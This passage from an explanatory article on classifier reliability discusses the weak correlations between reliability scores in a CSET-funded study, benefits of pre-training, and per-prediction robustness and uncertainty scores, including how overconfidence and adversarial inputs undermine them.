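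| Detection of foreign inputs | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Adversarial robustness was almost uncorrelated with robustness to shift on all three tasks. Most other pairs of scores also had correlations below 0.2. One exception was robustness to shift and calibration, which had a positive correlation of 0.20 to 0.32 across the three tasks. Adversarial robustness and standard accuracy had a weak negative correlation.

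Some of this independence comes from how Corso and colleagues set up the comparison. Because they divided accuracy under attack by standard accuracy, their score is one minus the attack success rate, which doesn't account for standard accuracy. Robust accuracy itself would probably have tracked standard accuracy more closely. (The score for shift is a ratio as well, and so differs from effective robustness, which compares a model with a fitted line.)

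They also subtracted the average for each type of training before calculating the correlations, so the table compares models trained in similar ways. It doesn't show what happens when a developer switches methods. Adversarial training was the only method that raised adversarial robustness substantially and consistently, but on the camera-trap task it always lowered standard accuracy and robustness to shift. This is another reason not to substitute one score for the others.

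#### The exception of pre-training

A few methods improved several scores at once. The best models made by fine-tuning a pre-trained network, which means training it further on the task at hand, averaged about 0.08 higher across the five scores than the best ordinary models. Combining the outputs of several models raised the average by about 0.12, and training on ordinary altered copies of the images raised it by about 0.08.

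In a summary published by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that funded the research, the research team says that pre-training improves all the reliability measures and slightly lowers standard accuracy. The technical paper supports a narrower claim. On the camera-trap task, pre-training clearly helped with shift, calibration and detecting foreign inputs, but the paper does not list adversarial robustness among the large gains. On the tumour task, low adversarial robustness was the main reason the fine-tuned models gained less overall. Pre-training is a good way to make a model more reliable in several respects, but developers can't count on it to provide robust accuracy.

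The team concludes in the CSET summary that a single technical specification or test for reliability would be a mistake, and that regulators should ask which aspects of reliability matter for each use. The results support this, although they come from three image tasks. The combined score is an average, so high scores can hide a low one. A model that scores 0.9 on four measures and 0 on adversarial robustness still gets 0.72. None of the five scores accounts for time or how often each kind of input occurs, so the combined score isn't reliability in NIST's sense.

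### Scoring the reliability of single predictions

A patient who wants to know whether one diagnosis is right learns little from an average failure rate. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, compare two ways of scoring individual predictions. An uncertainty score estimates how unsure the classifier is or should be. A robustness score measures how far someone could alter the classifier's learned probabilities before the prediction changed. This robustness score has little to do with adversarial examples, which alter the input rather than the model.

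Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, give a version that works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of its most likely and second most likely classes, the robustness of the prediction is

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

Distance here measures how much the odds of any two events differ between two probability models. The prediction can change only if the odds of the top class against the runner-up fall from $p_1/p_2$ to even, and $r$ is the smallest distance at which this can happen.

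| Top class | Runner-up | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The last row needs many classes, with the remaining probability spread thinly among them. It scores slightly higher than the first row, even though the classifier gives its answer only a 30% chance of being right. The score measures the answer's lead over the next most likely class, not its chance of being correct.

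It does guarantee that if the true probabilities lie within a distance of $r$ from the learned ones, a classifier using the true probabilities would make the same prediction. But nobody knows the actual distance, and even the best possible prediction can be wrong when the input doesn't determine the answer.

#### Testing a score by rejecting predictions

To test such a score, researchers reject predictions one by one, starting with the lowest-scored. A good score is lowest for the mistakes, so accuracy on the remaining predictions rises quickly. With the ten photographs, rejecting only the misclassified cat would raise accuracy from 90% to 100%, while rejecting a correct prediction first would lower it to 8/9, or about 89%.

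Detavernier and De Bock averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates to get one number for each score. They used naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature as independent evidence, on tables of medical, financial and other data. Neither kind of score was always best, so they also combined the two by taking a weighted average of each prediction's two ranks.

| Data | Uncertainty | Robustness | Combined |
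|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.9968 | 0.9961 | 0.9978 |
| Student results in Portuguese | 0.8898 | 0.8952 | 0.9067 |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | 0.9458 | 0.5738 | 0.9457 |
| Poll on healthy ageing | 0.4962 | 0.5159 | 0.4913 |

With these two scores, the combined ranking was better than both separate rankings on 8 of 14 tests and tied with the better one on another. Most of the gains were small. On the heart scans, the robustness score alone was very poor, but it didn't hurt the combined ranking, which gave nearly all the weight to uncertainty.

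*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extends the method to more ways of altering the learned probabilities. More robust predictions again tended to be right more often, and the new robustness scores were competitive with uncertainty scores.

#### Confident mistakes

An overconfident classifier can make these scores useless. If a network gives two classes scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and $r$ is 0.63. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, but it pushes $r$ almost to 1 for every clear prediction, right or wrong. Lassance and De Bock therefore recommend calibrating the classifier first.

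Calibrating a network on ordinary images doesn't make its confidence reliable on attacked ones. In the earlier example of a mixed classifier, the ordinary network gave an attacked photograph of a cat a 0.99 probability of being a dog and 0.01 of being a cat. The robustness score for that wrong answer is 0.99. A hospital that sent only low-scoring predictions to a doctor would not send this one.

Without an attacker, the same arrangement can improve reliability a good deal. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 predictions, and 40 of those mistakes are among the 100 lowest-scoring predictions. If a doctor handles those 100 cases, the classifier makes 10 mistakes in the other 900, and its failure rate on the cases it decides alone falls from 5% to 1.1%. Its robust accuracy doesn't change, because the classifier is the same. A tester who wanted to claim the 1.1% for a real hospital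 would have to measure it on patients like the hospital's, and measure it again as the patient population changes.
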